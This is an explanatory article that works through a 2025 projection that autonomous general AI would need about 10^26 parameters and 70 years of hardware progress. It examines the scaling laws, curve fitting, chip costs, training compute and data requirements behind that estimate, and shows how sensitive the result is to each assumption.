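# How many parameters and how much compute general AI autonomy would need, and the dates hardware trends imply

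## The parts of a projection: scaling laws, compute and Moore's law

In February 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and Renmin University of China projected that an AI system would need about 10^26 parameters to handle general language tasks autonomously, and that hardware would take about 70 years to support a model of that size. Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. The largest models with published parameter counts have a few trillion (a trillion is 10^12), so the projected model would be tens of trillions of times larger. Their paper, *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), derives both numbers from a test called the Survival Game, which counts a system's wrong attempts before it reaches the right answer.

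Other forecasters have used the same general method with other tests. They measure how AI performance improves with scale, extend the curve to a level they regard as autonomous or transformative, and use hardware trends to convert the result into a cost and a date. Their answers differ by decades, mostly because they make different choices at these steps. Understanding those choices requires knowing a few terms.

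### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a data set of 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. Researchers write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

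The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Filan, in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, explains it as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. A chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second, while training compute, written C, is the total number of FLOP that a training run uses up. Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from counting operations. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N FLOP. The total is 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the text the model is processing.

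*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Only 49 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only those do arithmetic, so the training compute is C ≈ 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12), or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 33 times too much.

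Most large models today therefore have two parameter counts. The total determines how much memory the model occupies, and the active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, was the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, and it activates 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to Kimi (2026). Kimi's model card lists 104 billion active parameters. A model with 10^26 parameters would have about 36 trillion times Kimi K3's total.

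### Power laws, scaling laws and compute-optimal training

The usual measure of a model in training is its loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, with ample data, the loss fell along a simple formula:

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13 for their data. The formula is a power law, a relation of the form y = c × x^k with a fixed exponent k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log c + k × log x, a straight line with slope k. A power law therefore appears as a straight line on a chart where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten, and a forecaster can extend that line beyond the measured data. A scaling law is a formula of this kind, fitted to measurements, that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute.

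The exponent is only 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. If the exponent were 0.1, a difference that is hard to see on a chart, halving the loss would take about 1,000 times as many, so a small error in the exponent changes the required size about ninefold. The error grows the further the line extends past the data.

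A straight line on such a chart also cannot go on for ever, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built this into their formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the lowest loss any model could reach, since the text itself is partly unpredictable. Forecasters call the loss above E the reducible loss. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, N, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, D. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. A developer who increases N but not D soon gains little, because the third term does not shrink.

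A developer with a fixed compute budget has to split it between a larger model and more training text. Compute-optimal training uses the split that gives the lowest loss. To find it, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each budget. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size for each budget. As budgets grew, the best model size and the best number of training tokens grew in nearly equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this result, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic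 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%.

The Chinchilla result overturned earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who had concluded that a tenfold increase in compute should go into a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text. The Chinchilla result implies increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, following the two rules would produce models that differ in size by a factor of about five. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, a training setting that Kaplan and colleagues had kept the same for every run, and partly to the small size of most of the earlier models. The 2020 trends had held over as many as seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), yet the advice drawn from them lasted only two years, which is probably a reason for caution when extrapolating any trend.

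Since N and D grow together, compute grows with the square of model size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. For 10 trillion parameters, they estimated 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, about a hundred times as much compute.

The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is only a guide. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the Chinchilla study, cites later work in which better data lowered the best ratio. The ratio also accounts only for training compute. A smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it, so a developer with many users may prefer to train a small model for longer than the formula recommends. The ratio also comes from models in which every parameter is active. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens per total parameter and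 about 670 per active parameter, and the Chinchilla study doesn't establish which figure to compare with 20.

### Moore's law and price-performance

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for at least a decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years. Moore's law in this original sense is about how many transistors manufacturers can fit on a chip at little extra cost. It is an observed trend, and no physical principle guarantees that it will continue.

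The popular version of Moore's law, in which chip performance doubles every 18 months, comes from the Intel executive David House, who deduced it from Moore's revised rate in 1975. He also relied on a second trend, Dennard scaling, in which a given area of chip kept using the same power as transistors shrank. That trend broke down in the mid-2000s. Zhan and colleagues used the 18-month version and assumed that developers could already train a model with 1 trillion parameters. Reaching 10^26 parameters from there takes about 46.5 doublings, or 70 years. With Moore's own two-year doubling, the increase would take 93 years.

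Neither version measures price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Price-performance can improve while transistor density stays the same, for instance when chips become cheaper or their designers adapt them to one kind of calculation. It can also lag behind density if each new generation of chips costs more. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research organization Epoch AI, told Filan in 2024 that the price-performance of chips used in machine learning had risen by about 35% a year over the previous decade, at a fixed numerical precision. Doubling every two years would require growth of 41% a year, and doubling every 18 months would require 59%.

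In the same interview, Sevilla estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold per year. Better hardware explains only a small part of that growth, most of which he attributed to developers spending more money. A projection based only on chip progress therefore leaves out the largest cause of recent growth, although spending cannot keep growing that fast for 70 years.

### From a threshold to a date in four steps

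Every projection of this kind chooses a threshold for autonomy, fits a curve of performance against scale, estimates the cost of the scale needed to reach the threshold, and converts that cost into a date. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* follows the same steps as the Survival Game paper but makes a different choice at each one.

Zhan and colleagues call a system autonomous on a task when the number of wrong attempts it makes has a finite average and variance, so that it finds answers reliably and with a tolerable number of failures. Epoch AI instead asks when AI could take over many different kinds of paid work. It avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" because the usual definition leaves open whether a system must surpass every human or only the median one. Epoch AI's threshold is close to a definition OpenAI adopted in 2018, a highly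 autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. An older standard is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its text from a person's.

A more recent approach measures the length of the tasks that an AI agent can complete. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as taking actions, observing their effects and adapting. The code around the model, known as the harness, calls the model repeatedly until the task is done. An agent's time horizon is the number of hours of skilled human work it can complete without help.

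The same systems can pass one of these thresholds and fall far short of another. Zhan and colleagues mention that some observers considered the imitation game beaten once chatbots had fooled human judges 40% of the time. In their own test, the language models they examined mostly received the lowest of three grades. Autonomy could therefore be already here or 14 orders of magnitude away, depending on the definition chosen before anyone fits a curve. Zhan and colleagues regard the rival tests as subjective because somebody has to pick the tasks and the pass mark. Their own measure has a cleaner mathematical definition, but treating finite variance as autonomy is also a choice.

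The curve's horizontal axis measures scale. Zhan and colleagues use parameter count, and Epoch AI uses training compute. Parameter count tracks performance to some extent. On a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, *JFinBench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.82 between score and total parameters across nine open models. But a curve plotted against parameter count alone misses improvements from other sources. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points above Kimi K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters, thanks to further training after the main run, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat three trillion-parameter models with about half their size.

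The estimated price depends on what the forecaster assumes must be bought. Zhan and colleagues count the chips needed to hold the parameters in memory and leave out the cost of training. Epoch AI prices computing operations, at roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar when it wrote. At that rate, the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of the DeepSeek example would cost about $24 million, excluding staff, failed experiments and any later stage of training.

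Zhan and colleagues assume that model size doubles whenever chip performance does, and arrive at a single date of 2095, seventy years from February 2025. Epoch AI gives a probability distribution, with a 47% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2043. A distribution suits the problem better because an error in the threshold or the slope changes the projected year.

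## From models of 72 billion parameters to 10^26

The Survival Game records a system's failure count on each question, meaning the number of wrong attempts before the right one. It then grades the system by its decay rate, the exponent that describes how quickly the probability of a failure count falls as the count grows. With a decay rate of α, the probability of x failures is roughly proportional to 1/x^α when x is large. At a decay rate of 2 or below, very large failure counts are common enough to make the average infinite, and the system gets the lowest of three grades. Between 2 and 3 the average is finite but the variance is infinite, which earns the middle grade. A system needs a decay rate above 3, where both are finite, to reach the top grade, the Autonomous Level. The models Zhan and colleagues tested had decay rates below 2 on nearly every language task. To estimate how large a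 model would have to be to reach 3, they measured the decay rates of models of different sizes from one family, drew a line through the results and extended it.

### Fitting a decay rate to each model

In the language tests, the failure count is the number of words that a model scores above the word a human writer used. Zhan and colleagues plotted how often each failure count occurred on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line. The points lay very close to a line between 10 and 100 failures, but the distribution curved downward below 10 and the points scattered above 100. Zhan and colleagues therefore fitted a power law only between 10 and 100 and took its exponent as the model's decay rate. The R² values, which equal 1 when a line passes exactly through the points, were close to 1 for models of every size and for Wikipedia, code and general text.

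The line fits well, but only over failure counts from 10 to 100. That is a single order of magnitude, and many smooth curves look nearly straight over so short a range. The grades also depend on whether failures have a finite mean and variance, which depends on the probabilities at very large counts, outside the fitted range, where the points scatter. Treating the fitted exponent as the decay rate therefore assumes that the tail continues along the same line.

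### Extending the line to a decay rate of 3

The models came from Qwen2.5, an open family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Zhan and colleagues plotted each model's decay rate against its size, again with both axes logarithmic, fitted a straight line for each task and read off the size at which the line reached 3. Mathematics, law and coding required about 10^18 parameters. Answering knowledge questions and writing patent applications or academic and medical papers required about 10^21. The figure of 10^26 is for general web text from C4, a large collection of English web pages. Even the smallest of these sizes is about 14 million times that of the largest Qwen2.5 model.

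A straight line on such a chart has the formula

α = α0 × (N / N0)^b

where α is the decay rate, N is the number of parameters, α0 is the decay rate of a reference model with N0 parameters, and b is the slope of the line. Setting α to 3 and solving for N gives the projected size:

N* = N0 × (3 / α0)^(1/b)

The slope b appears in the exponent as 1/b, so when b is small, a slight change in it has an enormous effect on N*.

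Zhan and colleagues plot the fitted decay rates but do not list them, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the 72-billion-parameter model has a decay rate of 1.3 on general web text. For the line to reach 3 at 10^26 parameters, b must be about 0.024. With that slope, making a model ten times larger raises its decay rate by less than 6%, from 1.30 to 1.37. Even reaching 2, the boundary of the middle grade, would take about 5 × 10^18 parameters.

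With the same slope, the decay rate rises from about 1.15 to 1.30 across the measured range of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The table holds the 72-billion-parameter model's decay rate at 1.30 and varies the slope by 20% in each direction.

| Decay rate at 0.5 billion parameters | Slope b | Projected size for a decay rate of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 0.029 (20% steeper) | 10^23.5 |
| 1.15 | 0.024 | 10^26 |
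| 1.18 | 0.019 (20% shallower) | 10^29.8 |

Changing the smallest model's decay rate by less than 0.03 thus divides the projected size by about 300 or multiplies it by about 6,000. An error in the largest model's decay rate matters less. If that rate were 1.35 and the slope stayed at 0.024, the projected size would be 10^25.3.

The result is this sensitive because the Qwen2.5 models span about two orders of magnitude in size, and the line extends another fifteen beyond them. Zhan and colleagues report one size for each group of tasks, as is common in this kind of work. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises that practice, because most methods return a single curve even though extrapolations are inherently uncertain. For general web text, a range of several orders of magnitude would describe the result better than 10^26, even if the straight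 line is the right shape.

### The downward bend, and curves with a ceiling

A straight line may well be the wrong shape. Zhan and colleagues write that the points came closest to one for coding and knowledge questions. On the other tasks, the curve began to bend downward as models grew, so the largest ones gained less than the line predicts. They acknowledge that if this continues, the line would seriously overestimate what larger models can do, and the required sizes would be higher than the ones they give.

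They use the straight line even though the largest measured models fall below it, and they call this choice optimistic. They reason that present training data and methods are good enough for small models but hold back models of 32 or 72 billion parameters, which might return to the line once researchers improve both. The Chinchilla formula makes this plausible, since it shows that adding parameters without adding text soon brings little benefit. But if the explanation is correct, the straight line describes a series of models that nobody has trained, each with enough data and good enough methods for its size.

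Newer models do better than older ones of the same size, which lowers the estimate. Zhan and colleagues chose Qwen2.5 partly because its models can approach the performance of models ten times larger. In the formula, such a gain divides N0 by ten without changing the slope, so the projected size falls from 10^26 to 10^25 parameters. A better training method would change the projection much more if it made the line steeper, but data from one family of models can't show whether that will happen.

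A curve that levels off would have a more drastic effect. Suppose that the decay rate approaches a maximum:

α = α_max − k / N^c

Here k and c are positive constants. As N grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and α approaches α_max without passing it. If α_max is below 3, no number of parameters is enough to reach α = 3, so the projection has no answer.

Measurements on existing models could easily fail to detect such a ceiling. For example, a curve with a maximum of 1.5 can pass through the same two points as before, 1.15 at 0.5 billion parameters and 1.30 at 72 billion. Between those points it stays within about 1% of the straight line, and it bends downward on the logarithmic chart, as several of the measured curves do. But the straight line reaches a decay rate of 3 at 10^26 parameters, while the curve never exceeds 1.5.

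This test may have a ceiling. A writer can often choose among several suitable words, so even a model with a perfect grasp of the language would sometimes rank a few of them above the one the writer picked. It is unclear whether that keeps the decay rate below 3, but the straight line assumes that it doesn't.

Estimating a limit from small models is hard even for loss, the most predictable measure in the field. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and found that the laws predicted loss well for models about ten times larger. They then made several independent estimates, each from 128 training runs, and extrapolated them further. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because each fit gave a different value for the lowest possible loss, and this value determines the prediction far from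 the data.

The same researchers compared two designs for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that differ in where they place a step called normalization. When they assumed that each design had its own lowest possible loss, extrapolating from their results showed one design eventually overtaking the other at sizes beyond those they had tested. The other design stayed ahead when they fitted the same data but assumed that both had the same lowest loss. They conclude that estimates of the lowest loss are unreliable until the loss curve has begun to level off.

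Their work is also relevant to the lower end of the Qwen2.5 line. They found that small models are much more sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how fast the parameters change. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A badly tuned small model scores too low, which makes the line through a family look steeper than it should. The effect fades with size and is probably weak at 0.5 billion parameters, but the table above shows that even a small error can matter.

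### Curves with breaks

A trend can also change direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break it is

y = a + k × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g × f)

In this formula, y is a measure of performance such as the error rate, x is the scale, and a is the value that y approaches as x goes to infinity. The constant k sets the height of the curve, and c sets its initial slope. The break occurs at scale d and changes the slope by g. The constant f controls how gradual the change is, and a small f means a sharp break.

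For a range of tasks, they fitted this formula and four simpler ones to part of the data and tested the predictions against the rest. Their formula predicted best on 69% of the image classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the runner-up was best on 14% and 10%. So curves with breaks are common, and allowing for them usually gives better forecasts than assuming a single power law.

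The formula helps only when the data reach the break. When x is well below d, the term (x/d)^(1/f) is almost zero and the curve is nearly an ordinary power law. With f = 0.1 and g = 1, a model at half the scale of the break differs from that power law by about 0.01%, too little for any realistic measurement to detect. Caballero and colleagues found this when they trained models to add four-digit numbers. The break came at about 415 training examples, and they could predict the later part of the curve only when they included runs with at least 720 examples.

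In the illustrative example for web text, if the slope halves just above 72 billion parameters, the projected size rises from 10^26 to about 10^41 parameters. If the slope doubles instead, the projected size falls to about 10^18.4, close to the published figure for coding. Measurements that stop at 72 billion parameters are compatible with either change. The downward bend on several tasks might be the start of a shallower slope or, as Zhan and colleagues hope, a temporary effect of limited training data.

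Fitting a curve with a break to the Qwen2.5 results would not resolve this. The formula has six constants, compared with two for a straight line, so a handful of models can't determine them all, and many different curves would fit about equally well.

### How far performance on tasks has proved predictable

"Downstream performance" means a model's scores on tasks such as exams and coding problems, as opposed to its loss on ordinary text. Loss usually follows a smooth curve as models grow, but downstream scores often don't.

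Part of the reason is that multiple-choice scores depend on the wrong answers as well as the right one. A larger model may give more probability to both the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and the score depends on which gains more. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues used five families of models to test how each step in calculating a score affects its correlation with training compute. On a science exam called ARC-Challenge, the probability of the right answer among everything a model could write had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong answers on offer, the share fell to about 40%. Converting the probabilities to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

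A failure count has the same weakness. It is a rank, and the right word's rank can stay the same while its probability rises, if the words above it also become more probable. But Zhan and colleagues combine the ranks of many words into one decay rate, and this kind of averaging tends to smooth out irregularities. The decay rate is therefore likely to be more predictable than the score on a single exam, though less directly tied to scale than loss is.

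Scores on individual exams can change irregularly as models improve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores sometimes fell, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. They also compared two studies on the ten tasks they shared, and three showed different patterns. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in the other, but the two studies had used different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses, and a trend emerged over a wider range. A narrow range of data can therefore mislead about whether a trend exists, as well as about its slope.

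Later work is more hopeful about extrapolating over modest distances. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments for *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They tested them on twelve benchmarks and fitted a formula that links accuracy, Q, directly to training compute, C:

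−log Q = A / C^k

As compute grows, the right-hand side approaches zero and accuracy approaches 100%. They fitted A and k for each benchmark on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a version of Caballero and colleagues' formula with one break. Each formula was more accurate on six benchmarks, so the results don't clearly favor either one, even over this short extrapolation. The simpler formula's largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

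This success depends partly on knowing the limit that the curve approaches. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and Krajewski and colleagues assume that a model with unlimited compute would reach 100%, except in a variant of the formula for benchmarks with faulty questions. Nobody has a comparable limit for the decay rate. Extrapolating from 72 billion to 10^26 parameters also covers a far greater distance. Krajewski and colleagues analysed this formula at a fixed ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, and at that ratio 6.7 times the compute corresponds to a model only about 2.6 times larger.

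Some extrapolations have gone further. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute. In one case, Caballero and colleagues accurately predicted downstream performance at 100,000 times the largest scale used for fitting. If that scale is compute, and if model size grows with the square root of compute, as the Chinchilla study found, the model would be about 300 times larger than the largest used for fitting. The Survival Game projection extends to a model about 10^15 times larger than the largest in its data.

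A line fitted to one family of models may also fail for another. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested two standard kinds of formula, one of which allows a break in the trend. They gave both formulas the models' true loss, so the formulas only had to convert loss into accuracy. Errors were still about four times as large on families that differed from the fitted ones in training data, size and design as on new runs of familiar models. A neural network they trained to forecast accuracy did better, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for the more common formula. But the network uses data from the first fifth of a training run, which no one can obtain for a model of 10^26 parameters.

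A similar problem arises over time because developers keep changing how they train models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the high end of the accuracy that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, and checked whether estimates from earlier models held for later ones. The estimates were fairly stable for four of six tasks. For the other two, the compute needed for a given score was less stable, even over these models' short history.

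Researchers in this field usually check a fit by hiding the largest models, fitting the curve to the smaller ones and comparing the prediction with the hidden results. Zhan and colleagues' charts allow a rough version of this check. On the tasks where the curve bends, a straight line through the smaller Qwen2.5 models would have overestimated the decay rates of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models, even within the two orders of magnitude that Zhan and colleagues measured.

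## What such a model would cost, and when hardware could supply it

Zhan and colleagues put a price on a model with 10^26 parameters by counting the chips that would hold it in memory. They chose Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, with 80 gigabytes of memory and a price of $30,000. Their total implies four bytes per parameter, the space that a 32-bit number occupies:

10^26 parameters × 4 bytes = 4 × 10^26 bytes

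4 × 10^26 bytes / (80 × 10^9 bytes per chip) = 5 × 10^15 chips

5 × 10^15 chips × $30,000 = $1.5 × 10^20

The chips would cost about 4 × 10^7 times Apple's market value, which was $3.7 trillion in February 2025. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so paying for the chips would take more than a million years of global output.

### How far the price could move

Developers often store parameters in two bytes or one, and sometimes in half a byte, rather than four. At half a byte per parameter, the model would fit on 6.25 × 10^14 chips, which would cost about 5 million times Apple's value. Even at one bit per parameter, the chips would cost more than a million times Apple's value. Developers can also make this saving only once. If chips improve at the rate Zhan and colleagues assume, the eightfold saving from using half a byte instead of four bytes is equivalent to four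 and a half years of progress.

Cheaper chips help a little. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's high margins by designing chips for their own use and paying partners to manufacture them. Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much computing per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. If memory per dollar improved by the same factor, using half-byte parameters on such chips would cut the original cost about fiftyfold, to roughly 800,000 times Apple's value.

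However, the sum leaves out buildings, networking, cooling and electricity. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about $35 billion. It has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, so a complete installation costs about $50,000 per H100 equivalent, two thirds more than the chip alone.

New Carlisle's power capacity is about 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, 5 × 10^15 chips would draw about 8 × 10^18 watts. That is about 45 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the model could not be run on today's chips at any price.

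### Neurons, synapses and parameters

Zhan and colleagues convey the size of 10^26 parameters by comparing it with the number of neurons in all human brains. They count 10^11 neurons per brain and 10^10 people, or 10^21 neurons in total, so the model would have 100,000 parameters for every human neuron.

Synapses would be a better comparison. Most parameters in a neural network are weights, and each weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. The closest counterpart in a brain is a synapse, the junction through which one neuron acts on another. A neuron typically has thousands of synapses, so a brain has between 10^14 and 10^15, and ten billion brains have between 10^24 and 10^25. The projected model has only 10 to 100 times as many parameters as all human brains combined have synapses.

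Existing models show how misleading the neuron count is. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is 28 times the number of neurons in a human brain but only 0.3% to 3% of the number of synapses. The largest Qwen2.5 model has almost as many parameters as a human brain has neurons, yet it got the lowest grade on most of Zhan and colleagues' own language tests. The synapse comparison is also rough, because a single number may not capture how a synapse changes over time.

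Zhan and colleagues also conclude that the model's computational complexity would far exceed the computing capacity of the human species. This doesn't follow from the parameter count, but a separate calculation gives it some support. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for one brain, or 10^25 to 10^26 for ten billion. A model that uses all of its 10^26 parameters for every token performs about 2 × 10^26 FLOP per token, so at one token per second it would do 2 to 20 times as much arithmetic as humanity. A mixture-of-experts model as sparse as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which activates about one parameter in 33, would do less than humanity at the same speed.

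### The compute and text that training would take

Training would cost vastly more than loading. At the Chinchilla study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10^26 parameters needs 2 × 10^27 tokens of text, and its training compute is

C ≈ 6 × 10^26 × (2 × 10^27) = 1.2 × 10^54 FLOP

An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Running at full speed, all 5 × 10^15 chips would take 2.4 × 10^23 seconds to train the model, or nearly 10^16 years, which is more than half a million times the age of the universe. At the price Epoch AI used in its compute-based framework, 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the training would cost $3 × 10^36.

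The same calculation gives less extreme results for the smaller sizes that Zhan and colleagues project, but training remains the larger obstacle for all of them. The table includes a 1-trillion-parameter model for comparison.

| Parameters | H100s to hold the model | Price of those chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time on those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (the size assumed trainable in 2025) | 50 | $1.5 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | 76 years |
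| 10^18 (mathematics, law, coding) | 5 × 10^7 | $1.5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^38 | 76 million years |
| 10^21 (knowledge questions, specialist writing) | 5 × 10^10 | $1.5 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^44 | 76 billion years |
| 10^26 (general web text) | 5 × 10^15 | $1.5 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^54 | 7.6 × 10^15 years |

A model ten times larger needs a hundred times as much arithmetic to train but only ten times as many chips to hold it, so training time on those chips grows in proportion to the model's size. A trillion-parameter model would take 76 years to train on only the chips needed to load it, so developers use hundreds of times more. Doing the same for the larger models would multiply an already enormous chip bill.

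Counting memory alone is most misleading for the 10^18 row. At one byte per parameter, the chips to hold that model would cost about $375 billion. Epoch AI tracks about $196 billion of AI chip purchases in 2025, so that is about two years of spending at the current rate. But training the model, which Zhan and colleagues would expect to handle mathematics autonomously, would take more than 10^11 times the compute of the largest known training run.

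That run trained xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Developers often keep such figures secret, so Epoch AI sometimes infers them from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size hardly matters here, because at the doubling rate Zhan and colleagues assume, it would shift the projected date by less than two years.

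Runs in late 2026 may well be several times larger than Grok 4's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 20 such runs amount to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Lee expected Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, to more than double this monthly capacity by the end of 2026, which would allow a three-month run of at least 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The compute-optimal run for a model with 10^26 parameters is still nearly 27 orders of magnitude larger.

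The training text doesn't exist either. The projected model would need about 2 × 10^27 tokens, roughly 60 trillion times the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. If ten billion people each spoke or wrote 20,000 words a day, and every word were recorded, they would produce about 10^17 tokens a year and need about 20 billion years to reach that total.

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that larger models need more training data and that developers would have to find ways to train them stably on a limited amount. Training for one pass over V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would reduce the compute to about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, which the 5 × 10^15 chips could perform in about 125 years. But the Chinchilla formula gives little reason to expect a good result, because the part of the loss that comes from limited text would be no smaller than for a model trained on the same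 text today. A sparse design with V4-Pro's ratio of active to total parameters would reduce training compute by less, a factor of 33.

### The calculation behind 70 years

Starting from 1 trillion parameters in early 2025 and doubling every 18 months, as Zhan and colleagues do, gives a waiting time in years of

T = 1.5 × log2(N* / 10^12)

where N* is the required number of parameters. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so each order of magnitude costs five years. A model with 10^18 parameters is six orders of magnitude away, or 30 years. One with 10^21 parameters is nine orders away, or 45 years, though Zhan and colleagues give this as about 40. The 14 orders to 10^26 take 70 years.

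Because the formula uses a logarithm, large errors in size become modest errors in time. In the illustrative example with the Qwen2.5 models, making the slope 20% steeper or shallower gives required sizes from 10^23.5 to 10^29.8 parameters, a range of about two million to one, but waits of 57 to 89 years. The starting size matters even less, since starting from Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would make the date about two years earlier.

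The rate of growth matters much more, and so does the unstated assumption that the budget for chips stays at $1.5 million. That is the cost of the 50 H100s needed to hold the 1-trillion-parameter model at the start of the calendar. After 70 years of doubling, the same amount would buy enough chips to hold a 10^26-parameter model. A developer willing to spend $100 billion on memory could buy them after about 46 years, when the price would have fallen to that level from $1.5 × 10^20. For the 10^18-parameter model, the same budget would shorten the wait from 30 years to about six.

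The formula's other assumption, that model size can double whenever chip performance does, works in the opposite direction. It is roughly true of loading a model if memory improves along with speed. In compute-optimal training, however, compute grows with the square of model size, so doubling the compute allows a model only 1.4 times larger. An increase of 14 orders of magnitude in size requires 28 in compute:

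T = 1.5 × log2((N* / 10^12)^2) = 3 × log2(N* / 10^12)

This doubles every waiting time. The wait rises from 30 years to 60 for the model for mathematics, law and coding, from 45 to 90 for the one for knowledge questions and specialist writing, and from 70 to 140 for the one for general web text.

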